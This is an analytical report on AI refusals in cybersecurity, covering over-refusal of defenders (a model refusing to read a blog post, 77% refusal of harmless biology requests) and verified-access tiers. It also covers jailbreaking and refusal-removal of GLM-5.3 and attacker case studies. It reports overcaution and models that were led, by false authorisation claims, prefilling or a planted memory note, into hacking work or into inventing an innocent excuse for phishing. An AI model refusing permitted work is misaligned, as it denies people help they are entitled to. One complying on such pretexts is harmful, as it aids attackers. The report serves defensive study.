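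Some people concluded that refusals had left defenders worse off than attackers. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told reporters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called for giving all defenders more powerful models without restrictions. Others wanted better control over who gets access. In the same CNA report, the analyst Shrenik Kothari argued that American companies should keep their safeguards but stop applying one refusal policy to everyone.

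The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency. It's weaker evidence that attackers have the advantage, since these attackers were free of safeguards only because OpenAI had removed them for a test. A criminal would have had to jailbreak a hosted model or find a capable open-weight one. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

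Verified access would have helped only if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. OpenAI added the company to its programme after the attack. Anthropic's lowest verified tier now covers incident response, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for it within two days, which is a long wait during a four-day break-in. Approval also would not have kept the stolen credentials in-house, since Anthropic generally requires verified users to let it retain their data. A company with sensitive logs therefore has a reason to keep an open-weight model ready even if a hosted one would do the work.

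### Checking who is asking

Models can refuse an honest user more often when the user states a legitimate purpose. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a small 2025 experiment on older models, found that adding that phrase to a harmless paraphrasing task raised refusals in two of the four models.

An identity check can separate defenders from attackers even when their requests are identical. Suppose 950 defenders and 50 attackers send the same request, and a check approves 800 of the defenders and 5 of the attackers. If the provider helps only approved users, it refuses 90% of the attackers and about 16% of the defenders. Its d′ rises from zero to about 2.3, even though the model's ability to interpret the request hasn't changed. If the check approved attackers as readily as defenders, d′ would still be zero.

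OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April. It was then taking a more open approach than Anthropic, which was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cyber requests, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested each option on requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting around a login or chaining exploits.

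| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. The figures are weak evidence about forensic work of the kind Hugging Face needed, which Blue is meant to cover. But they show that a refusal rate now depends on the user and access tier as well as the model. A tester with an ordinary account would find that OpenAI's technology almost never helps with advanced hacking, while a penetration tester with Red access would find that it nearly always does.

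Anthropic's three tiers also separate defenders from professional attackers. Defense Access covers malware analysis and incident response, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access, for organisations only, covers penetration testing and exploit development, with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for those who test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for it. Every tier still has prohibitions, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that its models may still refuse work that an approved user's tier allows.

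Users' complaints fit the test results. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* that when Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said it rejected anything even loosely related to hacking, including a request to read a blog post. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described high refusal rates as common among defenders using the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that even verified researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber kept meeting refusals, and gives this as one reason for training the model's successor to refuse less. These accounts don't show how common over-refusal is, because people whose requests go through seldom write about it.

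Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. In April 2026, Claude refused a harmless question from Graham Helton, a security specialist, about settings in a programming tool. Anthropic approved his application within days, as he describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). He thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust", and found that Opus 4.7 would then write ransomware for him, although the programme forbids this.

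Helton's account describes one person's test, and Anthropic has since replaced the single level of access he used with the three tiers and their separate requirements. But his account points to a risk that ordinary refusal tests can't measure. An attacker who passes verification, or takes over a verified account, may find the same model much more willing to comply than its published refusal rate suggests.

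## Open-weight models before and after their safeguards are removed

Identity checks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's work because the provider controls who can reach the model. Anyone can get an open-weight model without applying for access, and can then change how it behaves. A refusal rate for such a model therefore describes only the copy that the tester ran, and a modified copy with the same name and nearly the same abilities may refuse almost nothing.

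Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Testers have examined it as released, with a user trying to get around its refusals, and after the model was altered.

| State of GLM-5.3 | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As released | Openly harmful requests | Refused more than 90% |
| As released | 13 simulated cyberattacks | Refused none |
| Under pressure | False claim that the attack was an authorised exercise | Went along 64% of the time |
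| Under pressure | Prefilling, in which the user supplies the start of the model's reasoning | Went along 92% of the time |
| Altered | Simulated harmful cyber task | Went along every time |
| Altered | Openly harmful requests | Refused about 6% |

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

All but one of these results come from Anthropic. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The released model refused plain harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

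The researchers then altered a copy of GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals. According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, the altered copy refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of the harmful requests in three public sets, which average to the 6% in the table. An altered copy of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, refused 14%.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried each method 50 times. The 64% figure therefore represents 32 of 50 attempts, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The altered copy went along with the task all 50 times, but by the rule that FAR.AI used for its failed searches, its refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%. Its result is therefore consistent with the few refusals on the public sets. All of these percentages measure how often the model went along with the task, not how often an attack would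 have worked.

Anthropic found that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on, but only the false claim of authorisation was a like-for-like test. Vonk notes that Anthropic's developer interface doesn't allow prefilling, and outsiders can't alter Claude because they don't have its weights. These are real protections, but they come from keeping the model hosted and are not evidence that Claude's trained refusals would be harder to remove.

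Altering the model took about 2,200 GPU hours, which Anthropic prices at $4,400. (Tom's Hardware attributes this figure to Flash, in which case the full model may have cost more.) Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. FAR.AI spent only $278 for each universal jailbreak it found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google can block a jailbreak once it learns of it and ban the account that used it, whereas Z.ai can't repair an altered copy on someone else's computer. The alteration also weakens refusals on many subjects at once, and whoever makes it can give the altered model away. Several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), and people who download these pay nothing for the removal.

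### Why testers disagree about the released models

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and got what looks like the opposite result. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it left one benchmark unfinished.

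The kind of task explains the difference better than the model version does, although Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.3 to refuse more than GLM-5.2. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, got both results from GLM-5.2 alone. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI first sent the model 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

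The testers then gave the model ten exploit-development tasks. In each, it received a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, and the patch that fixes the flaw, and had to build the most powerful exploit it could. The model worked as an agent, using software tools over as many as 300 messages, and never refused.

The security firm Irregular ran the official release of GLM-5.3 through 13 offensive scenarios and recorded no refusals, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the newer version refused more offensive work in general, it would have refused at least some of these. Both versions seem to refuse when the user states a criminal purpose and to comply when the request contains only the technical work.

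Anthropic's figure of 64% falls between these extremes. The model refused a direct malicious request, but a claim of authorisation changed most of its answers. An attacker may not even need that claim, since leaving out the purpose is easier than inventing one. The same willingness to answer helps legitimate users, such as the investigators at Hugging Face who turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models blocked their work.

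CAISI and SaferAI judge answers differently, which probably adds to the disagreement. On malicious requests, CAISI reports the share of answers that its graders scored as fully compliant, so partial help doesn't raise the score. On the exploit tasks, it counts how many messages the model completed before a refusal or a block. SaferAI counts refusals. A model that often gives partial help could therefore look cautious on CAISI's malicious-request measure and completely permissive on SaferAI's.

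CAISI's findings on biology are less stark than SaferAI's. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded how complete and detailed the answers were, but did not check whether they were correct.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of harmless biology requests in *RefusalBench*, so some of its refusals in SaferAI's test may also have been over-refusals. SaferAI's result is good evidence that the two models behave very differently, but a model that refuses so often that it cannot finish a benchmark is not necessarily good at recognising harm.

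As in its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models without extra filters, but it left the public safeguards on for the American ones. Users of GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own service might have met more refusals. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers changed only the prompts, not the weights.

### Anthropic as a competitor

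Anthropic sells access to hosted models and doesn't release their weights, so it gains commercially if customers or governments come to distrust a cheap open-weight rival. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the test. Its post describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", although the model refused more than 90% of plain harmful requests in Anthropic's own tests. The description is defensible if a meaningful safeguard must survive a simple attempt to get around it, but a reader who sees only that phrase would expect the model never to refuse.

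Other testers support much of the account. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then, and Irregular's test confirms that the released version will carry out offensive work. The 64% and 92% rates come only from Anthropic's tests.

Different attacks might have given much lower rates. In CAISI's tests, public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, and CAISI judged the model moderately robust to them. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had done far worse under a common jailbreak in an earlier CAISI evaluation. The two evaluations used different requests and attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

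### Earlier evidence on pressure and fine-tuning

Before its test of closed models, Cisco ran a similar one on eight open-weight models as released. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (November 2025) compares attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over several. The success rate of the multi-message attacks ranged from 26% on a very small Gemma 3 model to 93% on Mistral Large 2. Each model's multi-message rate was two to ten times its single-message rate.

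All eight models are old, so their ranking is of little use for choosing among models from late 2026. The best result came from a model with only a billion parameters, which could have given an attacker little help even when it complied.

Hosted models have sometimes been altered too, even though their weights are private. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, usually to teach it a style or a specialised task. In February 2025, FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* that this access was enough to undo the refusals of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune.

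Those models are several generations old, so the result doesn't show that the same method would work on current ones. Providers have since adopted separate filters, which they can also apply to fine-tuned versions. They can also screen the customer's training examples, or stop offering fine-tuning for a model they consider too dangerous.

### How many altered models there are

The Financial Times reported that people had used one refusal-removal tool to make more than 3,500 altered versions of models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. A few popular versions probably account for a large share of the downloads. The figures leave out versions made with other tools or shared privately.

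A model's download count can be higher than its number of users, because one person may download it several times, automated systems may fetch a new copy whenever they start up, and some people download a model and never run it. The count can also be too low, because one download can serve a whole organisation or a website with thousands of customers.

Download counts also don't show why people download these models. Tom's Hardware describes altered models on Hugging Face as mainly meant for security testers to simulate attacks, although criminals can use the same files. Other people want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss drugs without a lecture. Investigators have found attackers using open-weight models, and some criminal services are built on them, but the 13 million downloads don't show how common either is. Because uncensored models are available to download, an attacker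 who wants one doesn't need the skill to make it.

### Hardware and lost capability

The largest models are hard to run privately. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and Flash has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs about 753 gigabytes of memory just to load, far more than an ordinary computer has. Tom's Hardware gives 306 gigabytes, which is closer to what Flash would need.

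Tom's Hardware estimates that a suitable set of eight specialised chips would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, or about $30 an hour to rent. Producing 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) at 100 tokens per second would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. It concludes that cost may be the biggest obstacle for attackers.

That estimate is probably too high for many attacks. In one of Anthropic's sessions, Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. Renting the eight chips for eight hours would cost about $240, if they ran the model as fast as Z.ai's service does. An attacker could also run several tasks on the chips at once, which would lower the cost of each task.

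Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle for a casual user but a modest expense for an organised group. An attacker can avoid needing it by using Z.ai's hosted service, but then has to use the released version of the model, and Z.ai can monitor the account. Smaller altered models run on a personal computer, where nobody can monitor their use, but they are less capable.

Removing refusals can also damage a model's other abilities, since both depend on the same weights. Anthropic found little damage in an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which did about as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few percent on some cyber tests. These results come from a well-equipped laboratory, and an amateur's version might lose more, so someone choosing among thousands of altered versions can't assume that each works as well as the original.

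The original model's ability matters more as a limit, because an altered copy is unlikely to do much that the original couldn't. In an Anthropic test of 100 difficult exploit tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Claude Mythos Preview on 6% and GLM-5.2 on none. The difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance. The scores suggest that removing GLM-5.3's refusals would give an attacker a tool for this kind of work, but removing GLM-5.2's would not have.

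Leading hosted models still do better. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. But some of those models were available only to vetted users, so the practical gap is smaller for an attacker who can't get vetted.

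### Countermeasures

A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of training the model to withhold it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with material about biological threats filtered out. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

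Filtering protects better than refusal training because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more work than unblocking knowledge the model already has. It doesn't help if the attacker can find the information elsewhere, since the filtered models could still use dangerous material included in the request. These models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter had removed.

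Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can identify many documents about dangerous pathogens and remove them with little effect on the model's other uses. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as repairing one, so removing everything useful to a hacker would also make the model worse at programming.

But some hacking ability comes from deliberate training, which a developer can choose not to do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. In autumn 2026, Chinese developers began to reduce the cyber abilities of models before releasing them, and to withhold some weights. Reducing a model's abilities makes it less useful to attackers who remove its safeguards, but also less useful to defenders. When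 the weights are withheld, people can use the model only through a hosted service.

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that selected partners got access first, and that only verified users would be able to use the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told them he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

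The later tests suggest that the safeguards did little to stop a determined user. The released model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic used simple methods to get past the model's refusals. Z.ai can use verification to restrict who uses a function on its own service, but not who uses the same function in a downloaded copy.

A delay can still help by giving defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get the model, but Z.ai's two weeks is short for this. Anthropic's partners had the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview for about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. That lag gives defenders with access to the closed models much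 more time than Z.ai's delay did, but it helps only if they find and repair the flaws before an open-weight model catches up.

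## What an attacker weighs when choosing a model

By late 2026, attackers could choose among very capable hosted models that resist jailbreaks, equally recent ones that can be jailbroken for a few hundred dollars, and modified open-weight models that refuse almost nothing but are some months behind in capability. The refusal rate alone does not determine which is most useful to them.

### The choice as a calculation

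An attacker's expected gain from using a model for a task is roughly

expected gain = C × S × V − price − effort − expected cost of detection

C is the chance that the model complies, S is the chance that its help succeeds if it complies, and V is what the task is worth to the attacker. Effort is the work of persuading the model or, for an open-weight model, setting it up. The expected cost of detection is the chance of a ban or an arrest multiplied by the harm it would do to the attacker.

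In CTC Sentinel (2026), Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the terrorism pilot described earlier, separates the first two factors in the same way. A model's capability limits how much help it could give, and its safeguards and disposition determine how much of that help it actually gives.

Suppose a task is worth $10,000 to an attacker, who can use a strong but strict model or a weaker, permissive one.

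| Option | Complies | Succeeds if it complies | Overall chance | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, asked plainly | 30% | 60% | 18% | $1,800 |
| Permissive model, asked plainly | 95% | 25% | about 24% | $2,375 |
| Strong model, with a cover story | 60% | 60% | 36% | $3,600 |

The permissive model is the better choice for an attacker who only asks plainly. The strong model becomes the better choice once its compliance passes about 40%, which would take only a fairly modest jailbreak. A cover story that doubles the strong model's compliance makes it a much better choice than the permissive one.

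For a task worth $10,000, using a cover story on the strict model is worth $1,225 more than using the permissive model, before costs. A 20% chance of losing an account that costs $500 to replace would reduce that advantage by only $100. If the task were worth $100, the advantage would be about $12, which might not justify spending half an hour trying to persuade the model. Attackers whose tasks are worth more therefore have more reason to work on a strict model.

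The choice also depends on how hard the task is. Either model can write a passable phishing email. If the permissive model succeeds 90% of the time when it complies and the strong one 95%, the overall chance of success is 86% with the permissive model and 57% with the strong one, even with the cover story. On a very hard exploit, the permissive model might succeed 1% of the time when it complies and the strong one 10%. The strong model then has the better overall chance when asked plainly, 3% against 1%, although it refuses most of the time. We should expect attackers to choose by willingness for easy tasks and by capability for hard ones. As open-weight models improve, more tasks become easy in this sense.

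C has to describe the whole task, not just one message. If a job takes ten exchanges and the model complies with each 95% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker gets through all ten only 60% of the time.

Attackers also act on their beliefs about models, and those beliefs may be wrong. Someone who has heard of only one chatbot will use that one, even if a less famous model would help more.

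### Three hypotheses about attackers

Some people expect attackers to move to whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists and other threat actors could "shop around" after one model's safeguards stop them. They infer this possibility from the gaps between models and don't claim to have observed it. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, which urges defenders to consider running their own models, describes the attackers they face as never bound by providers' policies.

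If attackers choose the models that refuse least, misuse should be concentrated in those models, even when more capable ones cost the same. Attackers should also switch models soon after a refusal, and when one developer strengthens its safeguards, misuse of other developers' models should rise.

A rival hypothesis is that attackers choose the most capable model they can access and persuade it to comply. OpenAI prepares for such attackers in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which commits the company to testing dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what threat actors could extract. This is a cautious assumption for a safety test, not evidence of how many attackers behave this way.

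On this view, attackers would choose models for their capability and try new ones soon after release, even strict ones. If a model refused, they would reword the request, falsely claim authorisation or make smaller requests before switching to another model. How well a model's refusals hold up against these tactics would then matter much more than how willing it is to comply at first.

The remaining hypothesis is that refusals deter or slow less skilled attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, argues that this applies even to safeguards that skilled users can remove, because opportunistic users may not know how or may not bother. Irreversible harms aside, the safeguards are worthwhile if the misuse they deter outweighs the delay to defenders plus any other lost benefit. For example, if opportunistic misuse would do $100 million of harm, safeguards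 that deter 40% of it are worthwhile as long as they cost everyone else less than $40 million. The paper does not establish what share safeguards actually deter.

If refusals deter people, many would-be attackers should give up rather than switch to another model, and those who remain should be more skilled on average. This prediction is the hardest to check because someone who gives up leaves no attack to investigate.

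All three hypotheses can be true of different attackers. A teenager may give up, a fraudster may find an uncensored model, and a well-funded group may spend a week on a jailbreak. The disagreement is about how many attackers of each kind there are and how much harm each kind does.

### Where blocked offenders go

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades. When a measure such as better locks or street lighting blocks a crime, offenders may move to another place, time, target or type of offence, which is called displacement. But crime sometimes also drops outside the area the measure covers, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

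In a 2009 review, Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement or diffusion. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the amount of crime displaced tends to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

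The 26% is a share of observations, so it doesn't mean that 26% of blocked offenders moved elsewhere. Some displacement also goes unmeasured, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may move to jurisdictions that supply no data. This problem is severe for an AI company, because it can't see what a banned user types into a competitor's model.

Displacement is probably more common among users of AI models than among burglars, because a burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood has to learn its streets and risk being noticed, while a chatbot user can open another website. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, judge that switching is probably easy in most cases but may be fairly hard when someone moves from a hosted model to an open-weight one. The crime figures are a reason not to assume that every attacker will switch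 models, but they shouldn't be used to estimate how many will.

Even frequent switching can leave a developer's safeguards with a large effect. Suppose a developer strengthens its model and blocks a group of malicious users. If 70% of them switch and the substitute is 60% as useful to them, the harm that remains is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of what it was. Harm from that group has fallen by 58%. In general,

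reduction in harm = 1 − (share who switch × relative usefulness of the substitute)

| Share who switch | Usefulness of the substitute | Reduction in harm from the blocked group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 58% |
| 70% | 100% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | about 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The reduction applies only to the users the developer blocks. If those users accounted for 40% of the harm done with the model, total harm would fall by about 23%. The developer's records would overstate the benefit because they would show all of the blocked group's misuse disappearing.

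Blocking attackers from one model may also push them to a substitute that is more useful to them. In the earlier example, an attacker who plainly asks the strong model has an 18% chance of success, and moving to the permissive one raises it to about 24%. If 70% of such attackers switched, harm would fall by only about 8%, and if all of them did, it would rise.

### Four grades of evidence

An attacker's use of a permissive model is weak evidence that they chose it because it refuses less. They may have chosen it because it was free, private, fast or already installed. Attackers' use of a model may also reflect its general popularity. If 40% of known attackers use a model, but so do 38% of programmers, the figures are little evidence that attackers prefer it.

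An attacker's stated reason is better evidence. An attacker might write to an accomplice that a model "doesn't complain", which at least shows that they considered refusals. But people often give only one of several reasons for a choice, and someone selling access to an uncensored model has an obvious motive to praise its willingness to comply.

A recorded refusal followed by switching is stronger evidence still, because it shows the order of events, especially if the same request went to the second model soon after the first declined it. Even then, the attacker may have switched because the first model was giving poor answers or because they had run out of credit. They may also return to the first model for other parts of the job. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* points out that a safeguarded model can remain useful to someone who already has a stronger, unsafe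 one, because the safeguarded model may run on faster hardware, come with better tools or be better at part of the task.

The best evidence would come from comparing two models that are similar in capability, price and ease of access, but differ greatly in how often they refuse. If attackers prefer the model that refuses less by a much wider margin than ordinary users do, its lower refusal rate is the likely reason. If a provider suddenly tightened its refusals and changed nothing else, researchers could also check whether malicious use fell there and rose on similar models. This would require data from several providers, and would still miss users who gave up or moved to private copies of models.

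### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers have written assumptions about substitution into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. These frameworks often refer to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, or one in which a competitor already sells a similar model. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of 13 published frameworks took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

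OpenAI's clause is among the most explicit. If a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the clause does not concern everyday fraud. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and in September the company used it to require stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

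The argument for such clauses, as in the last row of the table above, is that if every blocked attacker can switch to an equally useful model, strict safeguards prevent no harm but still subject honest users to refusals and delays. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that releasing an open-weight model adds little risk if the model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also acknowledges that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with what is already available.

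Williams and colleagues doubt that the necessary conditions hold. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. The table shows how much the first two conditions matter. If the rival's model is just as useful but only 70% of blocked users switch, the original safeguards still prevent 30% of the harm, and relaxing them would lose that protection. The *Frontier Safety Framework* therefore overstates the case when it claims that Google DeepMind's adoption of certain measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

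A company would also have trouble confirming that a rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, and testers can get very different refusal rates from the same model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Public comparisons such as FAR.AI's make large differences easier to see, but they don't show how many attackers would switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says there are no clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk, which leaves each company to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase.

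Even accurate judgements could lower standards over time. One careless developer could set the baseline for everyone, or many small relaxations could add up. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits this only partly. If the rival blocked 50% of attacks, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 55% and still keep that promise, although it might break the separate condition on overall risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their safety choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants in a simplified game face none of a company's legal or reputational risks, so the experiment is better evidence that competition can lower safety standards than of what any developer will do.

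Legal liability gives companies a reason not to rely on these clauses. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

Until February 2026, a similar clause let Anthropic lower the strong future safeguards it had committed to if a rival did not match them. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now starts from weaker commitments and will add some stronger ones only if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace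 of development.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors. Williams and Freund share some of this concern but came to view Anthropic's change more favourably. They argue that the old clause gave the company an incentive to claim its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, and that openly stating a weaker commitment is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow.

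Anthropic did not lower its safeguards when it made the change, and it promises to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. It makes no equivalent promise about hacking. The 2026 rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category.

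## What recovered logs and investigations show about attackers' choices

A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker assumes that blocked attackers would have gone to the rival anyway. Investigators can sometimes check this because attackers who use AI leave records. Coding programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save prompts on the user's computer, and some attackers store these files on publicly accessible servers. Providers can also see activity on their own services.

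In most published cases where a model refused, the attacker kept using it and changed the request. A few attackers switched to a more permissive model. The hackers behind two large campaigns in autumn 2026 relied mainly on permissive models, but there is no record that a stricter model had refused them first.

### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, published ten case studies based on prompt logs and other files it had collected. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most users told the model that they had permission, and it complied. Many claimed to own the target, or called the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split a harmful project into parts that looked harmless. One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, saved a note in the model's long-term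 memory saying that all targets were approved, and so did not have to argue with the model in each new session.

Talos saw this on all the models and platforms in its collection. If a one-sentence lie usually works, an attacker gains little by looking for a model that refuses less.

A Spanish-speaking attacker who had built an agent to find flaws in Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging service, did switch models. The first model resisted the requests. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the attacker moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The agent then probed a list of apps by itself and copied at least one app's database, which held data on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

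Among the criminal hacking cases, this is the best evidence that a refusal can lead an attacker to switch models, because the task stayed the same and the order of events is clear. The long argument suggests that the attacker would rather have kept using the first model. Talos doesn't name either model, so readers can't compare their prices or abilities.

One operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, kept using a model after it began refusing requests. The operator had asked for software to flood targets with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network, and the model built the basic tool. The model began to object when later prompts revealed that the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. It kept objecting even though the operator repeatedly insisted that the devices were virtual machines. By then the operator already had a working tool, so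 the refusals only made the tool harder to repair and extend.

Several things could explain why the operator didn't switch. Someone with so little programming knowledge may not have known how to get an uncensored model. The first model had also written the code, and a replacement would have had to read it first. The operator may also have switched later on another computer, where Talos would not have seen it.

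Another user, who ran a bulk-email business, wanted to send "account update" messages to old address lists. The model called this close to phishing, but dropped the objection after a single claim from the user that the recipients had once been members of the same website. It also made up an innocent explanation for the names of the lists, although the user had elsewhere described the people on them as other companies' customers.

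A model can also refuse one harmful request and accept a similar one the next day. Talos recovered 64 sessions from a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who may have been doing legitimate penetration testing in some of them. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and declined to write a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the user said something like "it's my own site" and the model attacked it. A user who has seen this has good reason to retry the same model after a refusal.

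Five of the ten Talos case studies include a refusal or an objection, and in one of those five the attacker switched models. Talos chose the cases to cover a range of activity, so they don't show how often refused attackers switch in general. In some of the other cases, the recovered files don't show whether the model refused. For example, Talos recovered instruction files and finished tools from a French-speaking credential thief but no conversations, so the model may have refused many times or never.

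### Rewording requests to Claude

Anthropic has published a much larger set of cases, though all of them involve its own models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons development. In many of them, Claude refused a request and the user then found another way to ask.

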